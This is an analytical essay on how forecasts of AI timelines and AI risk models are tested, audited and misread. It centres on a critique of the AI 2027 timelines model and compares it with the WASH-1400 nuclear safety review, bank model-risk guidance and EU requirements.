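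The latest medians from Lifland and colleagues for a Superhuman AI Researcher disagree, which will allow a better test. The filtered version of the detailed model gives February 2027, and a projection of uplift gives mid-2028. A straight-line projection of research taste gives July or September 2027, depending on how they treat uncertainty in its inputs. The actual date will be closer to one of these than to the others, but a single date can't show whether detail improves forecasts in general.

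Success with timelines would not necessarily carry over to risk models, because the later steps of a catastrophe depend heavily on how governments, companies and the public react. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, found that the technical forecasts in Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, held up, while most of its political and cultural ones did not. Similarly, AI 2027 describes China bringing its AI projects together under state direction in mid-2026, but by August its authors thought this had probably not happened.

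### An experiment that would settle it

None of these studies compares different levels of detail on the same forecasts with the same evidence. An experiment could do this by assigning forecasters at random to four groups:

| Group | Task |
|---|---|
| Direct | Give one probability |
| Direct with sub-questions | Read a list of steps, then give one probability |
| Coarse split | Estimate 3 conditional steps, which the researchers multiply |
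| Fine split | Estimate 12 conditional steps, which the researchers multiply |

Every group would get the same evidence and the same amount of time. Comparing the second group with the other three would show whether sub-questions help because they guide research or because the method combines separate estimates. Bosse and colleagues' result doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

The questions should cover chains of events that finish within months. For example, researchers publish a software flaw, criminals build a tool to exploit it, a ransomware group uses the tool, and a company reports a loss above $10 million. The early steps need to happen often, because nobody can score a conditional forecast unless its condition comes true. Different people should write several versions of each split, so that one badly chosen list of steps does not count against splitting in general.

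The experiment would need nearly 1,000 questions to reliably detect a gain of 0.009, as large as the one Bosse and colleagues found, if the difference between the two groups' Brier scores varies by about 0.1 from one question to the next. If 1,000 events each had a true chance of 2%, about 20 would happen, enough to cast serious doubt on a method that predicted 10.

AI forecasters make an experiment of this size practical. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they now match or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, but he lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges. People should also take part, since they supply most of the judgements in today's risk models.

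People would also have to check the outcomes. An expert reviewed 100 of the outcomes that Bosse and colleagues' AI systems had recorded and found that two had the wrong yes or no answer. At that rate, if events happened only 2% of the time, there would be about as many errors as events. Checking took 13 minutes per question, so checking 1,000 questions would take about 217 hours.

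## What a reviewer can check

Experiments have not shown which level of detail gives the best forecasts, so anyone who wants to rely on a model has to examine the model itself. The fullest public attempt is *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published in June 2025 by titotal, a computational physicist working in spare time. It goes piece by piece through the timelines model for AI 2027, the AI Futures Project's April 2025 scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. The project described the model in one of the scenario's five research supplements and published the code. Lifland checked a draft of the critique for factual errors.

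### The model under review

The program has about 300 lines and offers two methods of forecasting when a "superhuman coder" will arrive. This is an AI system that can do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast as a person and at one-thirtieth of the cost.

The first method extends METR's 80% time horizon from 15 minutes in 2025 to the length a superhuman coder would need. Lifland put that length at 10 years of human work, and his coauthor Nikola Jurkovic put it at 1.5 months. Both gave a probability of about 40% each to steady growth, with a doubling every 4.5 months in the median case, and to accelerating growth, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the last. The program then moves the forecast date earlier to account for AI systems speeding up AI research along the way.

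The second method, which the forecasters preferred, starts later, when AI systems match the best human on RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks. It extends the horizon from there and adds several delays for skills the benchmark doesn't measure.

### An absurd input and a curve that reaches infinity

A Reddit user had changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. That is 60 billion times shorter, so AI systems would need about 36 more doublings. The program's median date for a superhuman coder moved years later, to 2035, but the most likely date was still the middle of 2026, and the chance of arrival in 2025 was 5.8%.

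To find out why, titotal worked out the equation of the accelerating curve, since the write-up contained almost no equations. The curve reaches infinity after a fixed time, as does the later AI Futures Model's curve with a growth factor of 0.9. If the first doubling takes T months and each later doubling is shorter than the one before by a fraction a, that time is T ÷ a, or 45 months with the median values (4.5 ÷ 0.1). It doesn't depend on the starting horizon or the required one. Beyond that time the equation breaks down. For 2030, titotal got a horizon of −2542 − 11372i, which can't be a length of time.

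The effect is easy to see for Lifland's 10-year requirement, leaving out the research speed-up and counting 2,000 working hours a year:

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Steady growth | Accelerating growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 52 | 234 months | 45 months |

The absurd input delays the steady runs by more than 13 years and the accelerating ones by eight months. That probably explains why the median moved but the peak did not.

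The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, agreed that the test had exposed a fault. He thought the model should not let growth accelerate until AI systems can do tasks that take at least a few minutes, because before then they save researchers almost no time. But he thought the fault was harmless in practice, because nobody needed a forecast that starts from nanosecond-long tasks. He also accepted the infinity, because he thought it was fine for a model to output nonsense once it has reached a singularity.

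He is right that the published runs all started from 15 minutes. But the test still showed that, in those runs, T and a almost determine the date by themselves on the accelerating curve, because a requirement as long as Lifland's takes up 37 of the 45 months.

The forecasters gave T a range, but they fixed a at 10% in every simulation and didn't explain why. In the calculation above, setting a to 5% gives 51 months and setting it to 15% gives 28. They also fixed the starting horizon, although METR's chart showed error bars around it. A reviewer can find this kind of omission from a list of the inputs and their ranges, with no mathematics. Without the list, the omission is very hard to notice, because the other inputs spread the results widely enough that the uncertainty seems fully accounted for. Mowshowitz agreed that the ranges were too narrow, though he pointed out that the mixture of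 curves was meant to represent some of the missing uncertainty.

### Running the model backwards

Jurkovic estimated that AI tools sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30% in 2022–2024. The program therefore starts with a speed-up factor of about 1.1, which grows as AI systems approach the superhuman coder.

titotal ran the same equation back to 2022. The factor should have returned to about 1, the speed of research without useful AI. Instead it kept falling, and the result implied that progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022. The forecasters had set one point on the curve correctly and had not noticed what the equation did to the years before it. To get both 1 in 2022 and 1.1 in 2025, the factor for a superhuman coder would have to be only 1.17, which is hardly any acceleration.

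This backcast takes little work because it needs no measurements of AI progress. titotal compared the equation with a number that one of the forecasters had already published. Mowshowitz accepted the arithmetic but doubted that the mismatch mattered much, because AI tools might help only a little until they can work without constant supervision, and then help a great deal. He conceded that the program's smooth curve doesn't represent such a threshold and would need reworking.

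The program applies the speed-up to every run, so even the curve that the write-up called "exponential" accelerates. A reader who took that label literally would have wrongly concluded that 40% of the probability was on steady growth.

Finding one of the errors required no code. The forecasters had argued that companies now release AI systems sooner after training them, about one month for Grok 3 compared with a rumoured seven for GPT-4, and that this made accelerating growth more likely. When titotal moved the data points back to the dates when training ended, the earlier points moved furthest, so the trend became less steep. The shorter delays were therefore evidence against accelerating growth, and Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

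### Comparing the text with the code

The write-up's second method fitted an S-shaped curve to past RE-Bench scores to estimate when AI systems would reach 1.5, the score of the best human. An S-curve needs a ceiling, and the forecasters chose 2.0. They reported that the choice made little difference because ceilings from 1.75 to 2.25 gave similar dates, but all of these are above 1.5. A ceiling of 1.4 would have meant that AI systems never reach 1.5, so the sensitivity analysis tested only values that could not change the answer. When titotal let the data determine the ceiling, the fitted curve had already almost levelled off. Lifland and Kokotajlo reasonably replied that such a low ceiling makes no sense when METR's own reference solutions score 1.0.

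titotal then looked for the fitted curve in the program and found nothing. Each forecaster had simply typed in a range of dates:

| Source | 80% range for reaching 1.5 |
|---|---|
| The fitted curve | early 2026 to early 2027 |
| Lifland's input | September 2025 to January 2031 |
| Jurkovic's input | August 2025 to November 2026 |

Lifland explained that the fit had "informed" these judgements. titotal at first called the write-up false, partly because its summary table left out this input, which was listed in another table in the section on RE-Bench. titotal corrected the critique and apologised for the word "falsehood", but still held that most readers would have thought the fit went into the simulation. Lifland agreed that the text should have made this clear.

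The second method also contained a contradiction. One of the later delays assumed that horizons would be doubling every three months by then, but on the forecasters' own accelerating curve, the doubling time would have fallen to less than half that. A reviewer can find such a contradiction only if the same quantity appears in two places, so detailed models give more chances both to make this mistake and to catch it.

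### Two curves through eleven points

titotal fitted two three-parameter curves to the 11 data points METR had at the time. One was the accelerating curve, in which each doubling takes 8.4% less time than the last. The other had an exponent that grows with the square of time. Both matched the points so closely that no one could have chosen between them from the fit alone. By 2030, the first gives an infinite time horizon and the second gives a horizon of a few months.

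The full first method has nine parameters by titotal's count, and the second adds about five. titotal concluded that 11 data points cannot support so many. Mowshowitz replied that the forecasters had not chosen most of them to fit those points. This correction is fair but does little to support the model, because if the points were not used to set the parameters, they can't be used to show that the parameters are wrong either.

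To show how much freedom a modeller has, titotal drew six curves, each with a plausible story behind it, and endorsed none of them:

| Curve | 1.5-month horizon | 10-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's accelerating curve, with Jurkovic's medians | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Steady growth at the 2024–2025 pace | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| The squared exponent | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
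| Steady growth at METR's long-run pace | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth that levels off at 10 hours | never | never |

The first two can now be checked against later data. In November 2026, the longest time horizon METR reported for a public AI system was 27 hours at a 50% success rate, which is easier to reach than 80%.

### The reply, and the case for publishing a flawed model

Lifland replied on behalf of himself and Kokotajlo. They paid titotal $500 under a scheme that rewards people for finding errors, and promised to fix most of the mistakes. They agreed that the RE-Bench step could plausibly be removed, since it was left over from a version older than METR's time horizon data. They did not examine the criticism of the research speed-up closely, because it mostly concerned a version that Lifland had already replaced. At first they thought the critique would not move their median much, but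 Lifland later added that it plausibly would.

The replacement gave the 10% rate a range and moved the medians to 2029 and 2030. It also added equations for labour and accumulated research, most of which had no written explanation yet, and titotal declined to audit them. So the public had a thorough review of a model that its author no longer used. (The AI Futures Model, with its 33 parameters, later took its place.)

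The deeper disagreement was about what a model is for. titotal wanted a forecast to have either strong theoretical support or a good match with existing data before anyone based life decisions on it, and knew of people who had already made such decisions. Lifland and Kokotajlo answered that nobody could yet test every important factor against data, and that theirs was the "least bad" timelines model available. Publishing it let others see the reasoning and improve on it. Mowshowitz added that people have to make decisions about AI whether or not a good model exists. In his view, most other claims about the future of AI would fail much sooner under the same scrutiny.

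This is a good reason to publish the model but a weaker reason to trust its numbers, because the best available model can still be too poor to use. One commenter suspected the forecasters had adjusted the inputs until the output matched their intuitions. Lifland said he had tried not to, but had probably done it to some extent.

The tests titotal ran showed that the stated reasons did not support the date, but they could not show that the date was wrong. By November 2026 the AI Futures Project again expected an AI system to surpass the best human researchers in 2027, for reasons largely unrelated to the 2025 program.

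The economist Tyler Cowen took the episode as evidence that arguments about AI catastrophe need traditional peer review. Mowshowitz replied that titotal's critique was peer review, and that it had worked. But it worked partly by luck, because titotal had been content to ignore AI 2027 until millions of people watched a video about it. A less famous model with the same faults might never have received such a critique.

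### The reactor study that reviewers could not follow

Nuclear engineers had a similar dispute in the 1970s over a far larger model. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called WASH-1400, estimated the risk of accidents at American nuclear power plants. Norman Rasmussen's team used event trees, which start from a mishap such as a burst pipe and branch each time a safety system works or fails. They estimated the chance of each failure with fault trees, which trace the failure back to combinations of broken parts and human errors. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the 1975 study was the first of its kind, and no regulatory report had met a more hostile reception.

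In 1977 the commission asked seven specialists under Harold Lewis to review the study. After 14 months, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) approved of the method but called the study "inscrutable" in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. The study was nearly a foot thick, with eleven appendices and no index. Readers who tried to check a calculation had to follow it from the main text through one appendix after another, and often couldn't find the end of it. About thirty pages were duplicated word for word, and another passage referred readers to both copies without mentioning that they were identical.

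The reviewers could not tell whether the estimated chance of a core meltdown was too high or too low. Leaving out some causes of accidents had lowered the estimate, but ignoring trained operators' ability to improvise had raised it. The reviewers were certain only that the stated uncertainty was too small. Lewis repeated this in a television interview, The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, and believed that Rasmussen agreed. An industry analysis, Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, also found the range too narrow, by a factor of 13, but judged that the central estimate was probably 12 times too high.

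The review contains a close relative of the nanosecond test. In March 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled seven of a reactor's eleven pressure relief valves early on, and the other four after five and a half hours. If those four had failed sooner, the danger would have been greater, so Rasmussen's team calculated the chance of that. They assumed that the valves fail at random and took the observed 5.5 hours as the average time to failure:

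1 − e^(−5.5 ÷ 5.5) = 63%

The arithmetic is correct, and anyone can reproduce it. But the answer would be 63% however long the valves had lasted, because the same number is both the numerator and the denominator. Lewis and colleagues also knew why the valves had failed. The valves ran on compressed air from a shared tank, and the operators had used up the air, so chance had little to do with the failure. A reviewer needed to understand the plant to see this, and rerunning the calculation would not have helped.

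The range of subjects also made the review harder. The results depended heavily on human error, but the review group had no expert on it, and its members said that as non-biologists they could not choose between two theories of how radiation causes cancer. A finely divided model of AI catastrophe has the same problem. It may need reviewers who understand malware, criminal markets, insurance losses and AI training, and few review teams have expertise in all four.

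The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Statement on Risk Assessment and the Reactor Safety Study Report (WASH-1400)* (1979) set out its response the following January. According to the campaign group WISE International, the commission disowned the executive summary, the part most people had read, and no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable. It kept the method. When its researchers published a draft of the successor study in 1989, covering five plants, the commission ordered a formal peer review of the methods and conclusions because it intended to base policy on them. Touzet and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI, in which developers build the models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance.

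### Missing branches

Lewis and colleagues were not convinced that fires and earthquakes added as little risk as WASH-1400 had concluded. They also pointed out that no one can prove a tree of possible accidents is complete, so a modeller can only try to show that any missing accidents add little risk.

People are bad at judging this, as Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed in a 1978 experiment (*Fault Trees*, reprinted 2012). They gave people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start, with seven main branches, including the fuel system, the ignition, vandalism and "all other problems". The participants imagined 100 cars that would not start and divided them among the branches. Another group saw the diagram with three of the main branches removed. Anyone who noticed the gap should have put all the cars that belonged in the missing branches under "all other problems".

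Experienced garage mechanics increased that category by only about half as much as they should have, and people without their training did worse. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* later found that people who know more about a subject are less biased but still don't fully correct for what is missing. In the earlier study, adding detail to the branches made little difference to people's answers, but splitting one branch into two made it seem more important, much as describing a risk in separate parts raises people's estimate of the total.

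An incomplete model can look complete even to an expert, and a reviewer who starts by reading it will tend to overlook whatever it omits. It is better to list the possible causes of the disaster before opening the model, and then compare the two. This takes an afternoon. It works for a direct estimate too, but a direct estimate has no branches to compare with the list, so the reviewer would have to ask whoever made it which causes they considered.

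### How the number of tests grows

These audits suggest what a reviewer can do with models of different sizes:

| Form of the model | What a reviewer can check | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| One direct estimate | Whether other people agree, and whether the reasons are sound | Which belief produced the number |
| Three to eight parameters in written equations | Limits and extreme cases on paper, every input, rival curves | Whatever the equations leave out |
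| About 14 parameters, with code | The same by running it, plus whether text and code agree | Most combinations of structural choices |
| A study a foot thick | Selected calculations, if the reviewer can find them | Whether the total is too high or too low |

The smallest useful test is to run the model with one input at its low value and then at its high value, which takes two runs per input. But two inputs can matter together when neither matters alone, so a careful reviewer also tests pairs, which takes four runs per pair. Testing every combination of low and high values takes 2ⁿ runs for n inputs.

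| Inputs | One at a time | In pairs | Every combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 12 | 8 |
| 8 | 16 | 112 | 256 |
| 14 | 28 | 364 | 16,384 |
| 33 | 66 | 2,112 | 8.6 billion |

At a hundredth of a second per run, trying every combination of input values takes less than three minutes for the 14-input model and 2.7 years for the 33-input model. A Monte Carlo simulation avoids this by running only a sample of the combinations. But it doesn't test whether the ranges are right, and it would not have revealed that a rate had no range.

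Computing the result takes little time compared with checking the inputs. If a reviewer needs two hours to trace one input to its source, 14 inputs take 28 hours and 33 take 66. SaferAI's nine experts produced 1,800 numbers in each round. Tracing one round's numbers at that pace would take almost two years of full-time work, so a reviewer could only check a sample.

Choices about a model's structure add more to check. titotal's most serious findings came from asking what would happen with a different curve, and each choice of curve doubles or triples the number of models to compare. Few reviewers will compare them all, so the more finely a model is divided, the more its readers depend on the modeller to point out which parts deserve attention.

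Poor documentation, like size, makes a model hard to check. WASH-1400 would have been easier to review with an index and consistent page numbers, and the AI 2027 write-up would have been easier with equations. titotal spent much of the critique working out what the program did.

### Checking a model without outcomes

The experts at the 2026 workshop on AI risk modelling looked for tests that don't require a catastrophe. Jackson and colleagues describe three.

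Researchers could validate a model part by part, for example by running trials on a practice network with and without AI assistance. They would compare the results with the model's estimate before using them to update the model, since a model already updated on the results will match them. Such trials may become the only source of a baseline for what people can do without AI, because records of real attacks will stop providing one as criminals adopt AI without announcing it.

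Detail makes this kind of test possible, but testing each step separately takes many more participants. If an AI system raised the chance of success at each of the seven steps in the invented attack from 80% to 85%, the chance of completing the whole attack would rise from 21% to 32%. By the usual standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), a trial of the whole attack would need about 245 people in each group, or 490 in total. A trial of one step would need about 900 in each group, because the difference is only five points, so seven separate trials would need about 12,600 people in total. Those trials would show which steps the AI system helps with, while a trial of the whole attack would show mainly that it helps.

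The second proposal is to keep an assumption log, like the one British guidance asks government analysts to keep, and to watch for news that would overturn an entry, such as an unfamiliar kind of attack or a surprising test result. Possible sources include incident databases, intelligence reports on attackers and AI companies' records of how people use their systems. Most participants thought modellers should revise their models when such news arrives instead of waiting for a fixed date. A log would also have helped titotal, because an entry for the 10% rate with no evidence listed would have been hard to overlook.

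The last proposal is to test whether the ranking of inputs is stable. One way to rank them is by their Shapley values, which divide a change in the result among the inputs that caused it. Suppose AI doubles the number of attackers and raises their chance of success by half, so that yearly damage goes from $100 million to $300 million. The number of attackers accounts for $100 million of the increase if it changes first and $150 million if it changes second. Its Shapley value is the average of the two, $125 million, which leaves $75 million for the chance of success.

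A reviewer can repeat this with another expert's numbers. If that expert expects 20% more attackers and twice the chance of success, the values are $30 million and $110 million, which reverses the ranking. A defender who had planned to keep new criminals out of the market would then have reason to strengthen networks instead. If the ranking stays the same with every expert's numbers, the choice of experts matters less.

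Jackson and colleagues warn that such tests measure only whether a model is coherent. They also suggest that an error in an input matters less if that input barely affects the result. That is often true, but in the AI 2027 program the starting horizon barely affected the result on the accelerating curve, and this was a flaw in the model. A reviewer therefore has to decide beforehand which inputs ought to matter. The ranking also can't include a cause that the modeller left out, so it can't reveal a missing branch.

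## What breaks when a model passes between organizations

titotal could write to the AI 2027 forecasters and ask what a line of their code meant. A regulator, company or newspaper that takes up someone else's model often has only a number, a graph or a website, and has to guess the rest. Most of the documented mistakes are small, and several were made by people who know the subject well. Officials who are new to it will probably make more.

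### A number copied without its meaning

Kwa took an outdated uplift of 1.6 from the AI Futures Project's website instead of 1.8. This small error mattered because his S-curve ran through two estimates of the automated share, and he calculated the second as 1 − 1/uplift, which gives 37.5% for 1.6 and 44% for 1.8. With the correct share, the curve reaches 95% automation at a time horizon of about one year instead of 14 years.

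Uplift can also be parallel, which compares AI assistance to having more engineers, or serial, which compares it to having faster ones. In the AI Futures Model, serial uplift is the square root of parallel uplift, so 1.8 times as many engineers are equivalent to engineers who work 1.34 times as fast. Kwa and Lifland confirmed in their discussion that they both meant parallel uplift. The last row below shows what would have happened if someone had passed on the serial figure without labeling it as serial.

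| Uplift put into Kwa's calculation | Share automated, start of 2026 | Time horizon at 95% automation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6, the outdated figure | 37.5% | 14 years |
| 1.8, the correct figure | 44% | 1.1 years |
| 1.34, the serial equivalent of 1.8 | 25% | over a billion years |

The results differ this much because the calculation extends a curve far beyond two points that are close together. The correction strengthens Kwa's argument that very late dates are unlikely. But nobody could have guessed from the size of the copying error how far it would move the answer.

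Copying a model's parameter ranges correctly can also produce a different model if the constraint linking them is left out. In Kwa's model, the exponents for labour and computing power have to add up to between 0.8 and 1. The labour exponent can be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.35, and the computing power exponent from 0.52 to 0.88. Someone who copied those two ranges into a new program and drew from each independently would get sums from 0.62 to 1.23. At the top of that range, doubling both labour and computing power raises research output 2.3-fold, which Kwa's assumptions rule out.

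### Graphs that lose their labels

The AI 2027 website showed a curve of rising time horizons in a note explaining the forecast of a superhuman coder in early 2027. Scott Alexander, the blogger who wrote the scenario's text, called a version of it "AI 2027's prediction". Kokotajlo posted that a new data point was consistent with the scenario's prediction of accelerating growth. But titotal discovered that the forecasting program had not produced the curve. Lifland said it was meant to give a rough sense of the model. He then plotted simulations in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, as in the story, and agreed that the curve did not represent them well.

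According to the caption, each doubling of the time horizon gets 15% easier, but the program used 10%. That difference can bring the predicted arrival nine months closer. The last data point was also at 30 minutes instead of 15, and the two earliest points were missing. The authors had removed them because horizons of a few seconds seemed too short to mean much, but titotal noted that the curve fitted worse with those points included.

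Alexander also posted a graph of 50% time horizons labelled as 80% ones, and corrected it when titotal told him. In March 2025, the best AI system's horizon was about 50 minutes at a 50% success rate and 15 minutes at 80%. Anyone who mistook the 50% horizon for the 80% one would have overstated progress by 1.7 doublings, or about eight months at the program's median pace.

These mistakes matter most when people use such a graph to judge a forecast. If the curve didn't come from the model, a new AI system that falls on it can't confirm the model, though it seems to.

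### Whose opinion the default shows

The AI Futures Model's website lets readers choose among the authors' settings, but most people see only the default, which until January 2026 was Lifland's. The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror all presented the result as Kokotajlo's view, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The page had stated in its top left corner whose settings it was using. After the articles appeared, the project made Kokotajlo's settings the default.

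That corrects readers who assume the site shows his opinion, but the default is still one person's opinion. At the time, the two men's medians for an Automated Coder were more than two years apart. A link to the site doesn't identify a forecast unless it also records the settings and the date, since the project keeps changing the model.

The same newspapers compared 2027, which had been the authors' single most likely year, with later figures based on medians. A median can fall years after the most likely year when the late dates extend over decades. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to January 2035. A reader who compared 2027 with Lifland's new median would see a delay of at least seven years, about twice the actual change in his median.

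Even the word "median" can mean two things. The AI Futures Project distinguishes the median of all the simulations from the result of one run with every parameter at its median, and warns that they sometimes differ significantly. Suppose a project faces two successive delays, each equally likely to last 1, 2 or 12 months. If both last their median of 2 months, the total is 4 months. But the median of the nine possible totals is 13 months, because five of the nine include at least one 12-month delay.

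For months, it was also unclear whether the forecasts assumed that anyone would slow AI down. The project's supplementary notes implied that its dates allowed for governments doing so, while some forecasters were assuming that no one would. In August 2026 they agreed to forecast what would happen if AI advanced as fast as is technically feasible. Some of the change in their dates between January and August may therefore reflect a change in what they were forecasting.

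### Milestones that sound alike

Three milestones appear in neighbouring forecasts, and readers easily treat them as one:

| Milestone | Where it appears | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | AI 2027's timelines model | An AI system does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and at one-thirtieth of the cost |
| Automated Coder | AI Futures Model | The leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding |
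| 99% automation | Kwa's model | AI systems can do 99% of the tasks in AI research, including those that are not coding |

Lifland regards the superhuman coder as somewhat more capable than the Automated Coder, so replacing the first with the second in a forecast makes the date earlier even if nothing else changes. Kwa's milestone is harder to compare with Lifland's. Kwa suggested in discussion that full automation of coding corresponds to about 95% automation of research, and in the run with his parameters at their midpoints, automation passes 95% during 2030. Lifland's date for an Automated Coder is early 2032, so on that conversion the two models disagreed by about two years. Kwa's headline median of late 2032 was close to Lifland's date only because it was for a different milestone.

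Definitions can also change within one person's record. The AI Futures Project published a graph of Kokotajlo's median date for AGI since 2018. The first point, 2070, is inferred from the 30% chance he gave to machines reaching parity with human intelligence by 2040. The November 2020 point is his median for a "point of no return", and the November 2023 point is for AI able to automate 99% of fully remote jobs. The project explains this in its notes, but someone who copied only the graph could mistake answers to at least three different questions for a series of answers to one.

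### Numbers from people who did not build the model

Expert elicitation also passes a model between organisations, because the modellers give outside specialists a structure and get numbers back. For SaferAI's cyber models, Murray and colleagues used different experts to refine the scenarios, review each baseline, estimate uplift and check the simulated specialists' answers. More reviewers should catch more bad numbers, but someone judging one part may not know what the modellers meant by another.

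SaferAI's ransomware model, for instance, has no step for hiding from defences, because the team counted this within the other steps. Suppose two experts both know that defenders catch 30% of attackers who would otherwise have succeeded. If one assumes that hiding has its own step and leaves the 30% out everywhere, the estimated chance of success will be 1.4 times too high. The other might deduct the full 30% at each of four steps, which multiplies the chance by 0.24 instead of 0.7 and makes the estimate about a third of what it should be.

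SaferAI's facilitated discussion between rounds gave the nine experts a chance to notice such differences, but an expert who receives a spreadsheet by email doesn't get one. A single overall estimate of the attack's success would avoid the problem, since there would be no other steps to confuse it with.

### Separate teams and the same reactor

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre organised four benchmark exercises to test how much the result of a nuclear safety analysis depends on who does it. In each, separate teams worked on the same realistic problem, and the organisers compared their answers. The exercises covered the reliability of whole systems, failures with a shared cause, human error, and the sequence of events in an accident. Poucet (1991) summarises them in *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development*.

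The *European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis* (1987) describes how ten teams analysed shared causes of failure in the backup water supply of the Grohnde reactor in West Germany. All ten worked on the same set of problems. The organisers wanted to measure the uncertainty and eventually agree on standard procedures, which suggests that they did not think a shared plant description would be enough to make the results comparable.

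One contractor's account, the *Benchmark exercise of the European Community on common cause failure* (1986), warns that two kinds of error can make results extremely pessimistic when data from one system are applied to another with a different number of backups. An invented example shows how this might happen. In a plant with two pumps, each fails 1% of the time, and one failure in ten also disables the other pump, so both fail together 0.1% of the time. An analyst who uses that 0.1% for a plant with four pumps assumes that whatever disables two will disable all four. If the third and fourth pumps each independently survive half of those events, all four fail together only 0.025% of the time, a quarter of the borrowed figure.

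SaferAI's ransomware model includes the chance that an attacker spreads through a small company's network. Using that number for a hospital group would be the same mistake, because it depends on both the attacker and the kind of target.

*Survey of methods used to assess human reliability* (Poucet, 1988) describes an exercise on human error with fifteen teams from eleven countries, including plant operators and licensing bodies. Their results varied considerably, partly because they worked at different levels of detail. The usual definition of a human failure covers any action or inaction that disables part of a plant, but it doesn't specify how many separate tasks to count, so some teams could treat as one event what others divided into several. The organisers needed three rounds to control the level of detail well enough to compare the answers.

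The nuclear evidence is probably the closest available for models of AI catastrophe, where a step such as "gains access to the network" is just as easy to break down in different ways. The nuclear teams also had advantages that AI modellers lack, including a real plant to inspect and an agreed description of how it worked.

Researchers in the United States later separated the effect of the method from the effect of the people using it. At least two teams applied each method to the same emergencies, and the researchers compared their predictions with how real crews performed in a training simulator. AI modellers could copy the first half of this design now by giving two organisations the same scenario and model structure, asking each to find its own numbers, and comparing the results. If the results differ by more than the published range allows, the range leaves out the effect of who makes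 the estimates.

### What banks do with models they buy

Banks have bought models from other companies for decades, and their supervisors have issued guidance on what a buyer should do. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and a third agency replaced guidance that dated from 2011. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that the new text sets no enforceable standards and that examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

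The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* applies its advice on purchased products to data and individual parameter values as well as complete models. By that standard, Kwa's borrowed uplift figure would have needed checking just as much as a borrowed program. Under the guidance, the same principles apply even if the seller keeps the code, data or method secret. The buyer should understand the model's design, the data behind it and how well it has performed, then keep comparing its output with events. The buyer should also document and justify any adjustments to the model.

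The 2011 version put more pressure on sellers. According to RiskSpan, a consultancy, it told banks to require sellers to provide evidence about how the product was built and meant to be used, and to state where using it might cause problems. A regulator could sensibly set the same condition before relying on an AI company's risk model because, unlike a member of the public, it can insist on answers.

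Two exclusions in the 2026 text would matter if anyone adapted it for AI risk. The first is generative AI, which SaferAI used to simulate experts for eight of its nine models, so the guidance would not cover the source of most of those estimates. The second is simple arithmetic of the kind found in spreadsheets. The AI Futures Project's three-parameter formula for an Automated Coder might well fall under the second exclusion, although people may base larger decisions on it than on many bank models.

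The supervisors also warn that even a sound model becomes risky when used for a purpose its builders did not intend. A total is easy to misuse in this way. SaferAI's ransomware model gives a most likely damage of $196 million a year for an AI system with top scores. Jackson and colleagues describe California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI, as concerned with events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. An official who saw only the $196 million figure could not tell whether it meant 245 attacks a year costing $0.8 million each, all far below the law's threshold, or a single billion-dollar attack about every five years.

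### What to hand over, and to whom

The European Union now asks AI companies for risk models without specifying what the models should look like. The code of practice that accompanies its AI Act calls on providers of the most advanced general-purpose AI who sign it to model systemic risks as well as estimate them (Measure 3.3), and to use "state of the art" methods. Jackson and colleagues point out that the code does not define the state of the art and that specialists have not agreed on it. Two companies could both try in good faith to comply and produce models with different steps, different harms and different levels of detail. Regulators would then have the problem the Joint Research Centre had, but with models of different AI systems instead of a common reactor.

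Some participants at the workshop behind that paper thought AI companies should build at least the baseline models, since they know their systems best. Outside evaluators would then check, challenge or extend the models using their own information. Jackson and colleagues suggest assigning evaluators at random from a pool to support their rule that no organisation should audit a developer it has served. Random assignment would stop a company from choosing a friendly evaluator.

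The pool of reviewers would be small. The workshop paper compares two leading ways of modelling AI risk, and Murray and Jackson, who led the work on them, co-wrote it. Their knowledge makes the paper better informed, but an audit by people who had built the model would break the rule the paper recommends. Until more people learn to do this work, a regulator may have to borrow reviewers from nuclear safety or insurance and teach them about AI.

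Secrecy is a harder problem. A complete model of a biological attack could help an attacker, and a model of a company's weaknesses could embarrass the company. Workshop participants favoured tiered disclosure, with general findings shared widely and detailed scenarios and parameters shared with trusted technical bodies according to their legal role and security clearance. They thought a model's structure would often be more useful to outsiders than its raw values, which are more sensitive and less likely to apply elsewhere.

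The audit of AI 2027 supports this only in part. titotal could see from the structure alone that the accelerating curve reaches infinity, but needed the numbers to find that the research speed-up conflicted with the forecasters' own view of 2022. A public version with the structure and no numbers would allow some of the most important checks and rule out others, so someone trusted has to run the full model and report the results. In biology, a list of the steps could even be more dangerous than the probabilities attached to them.

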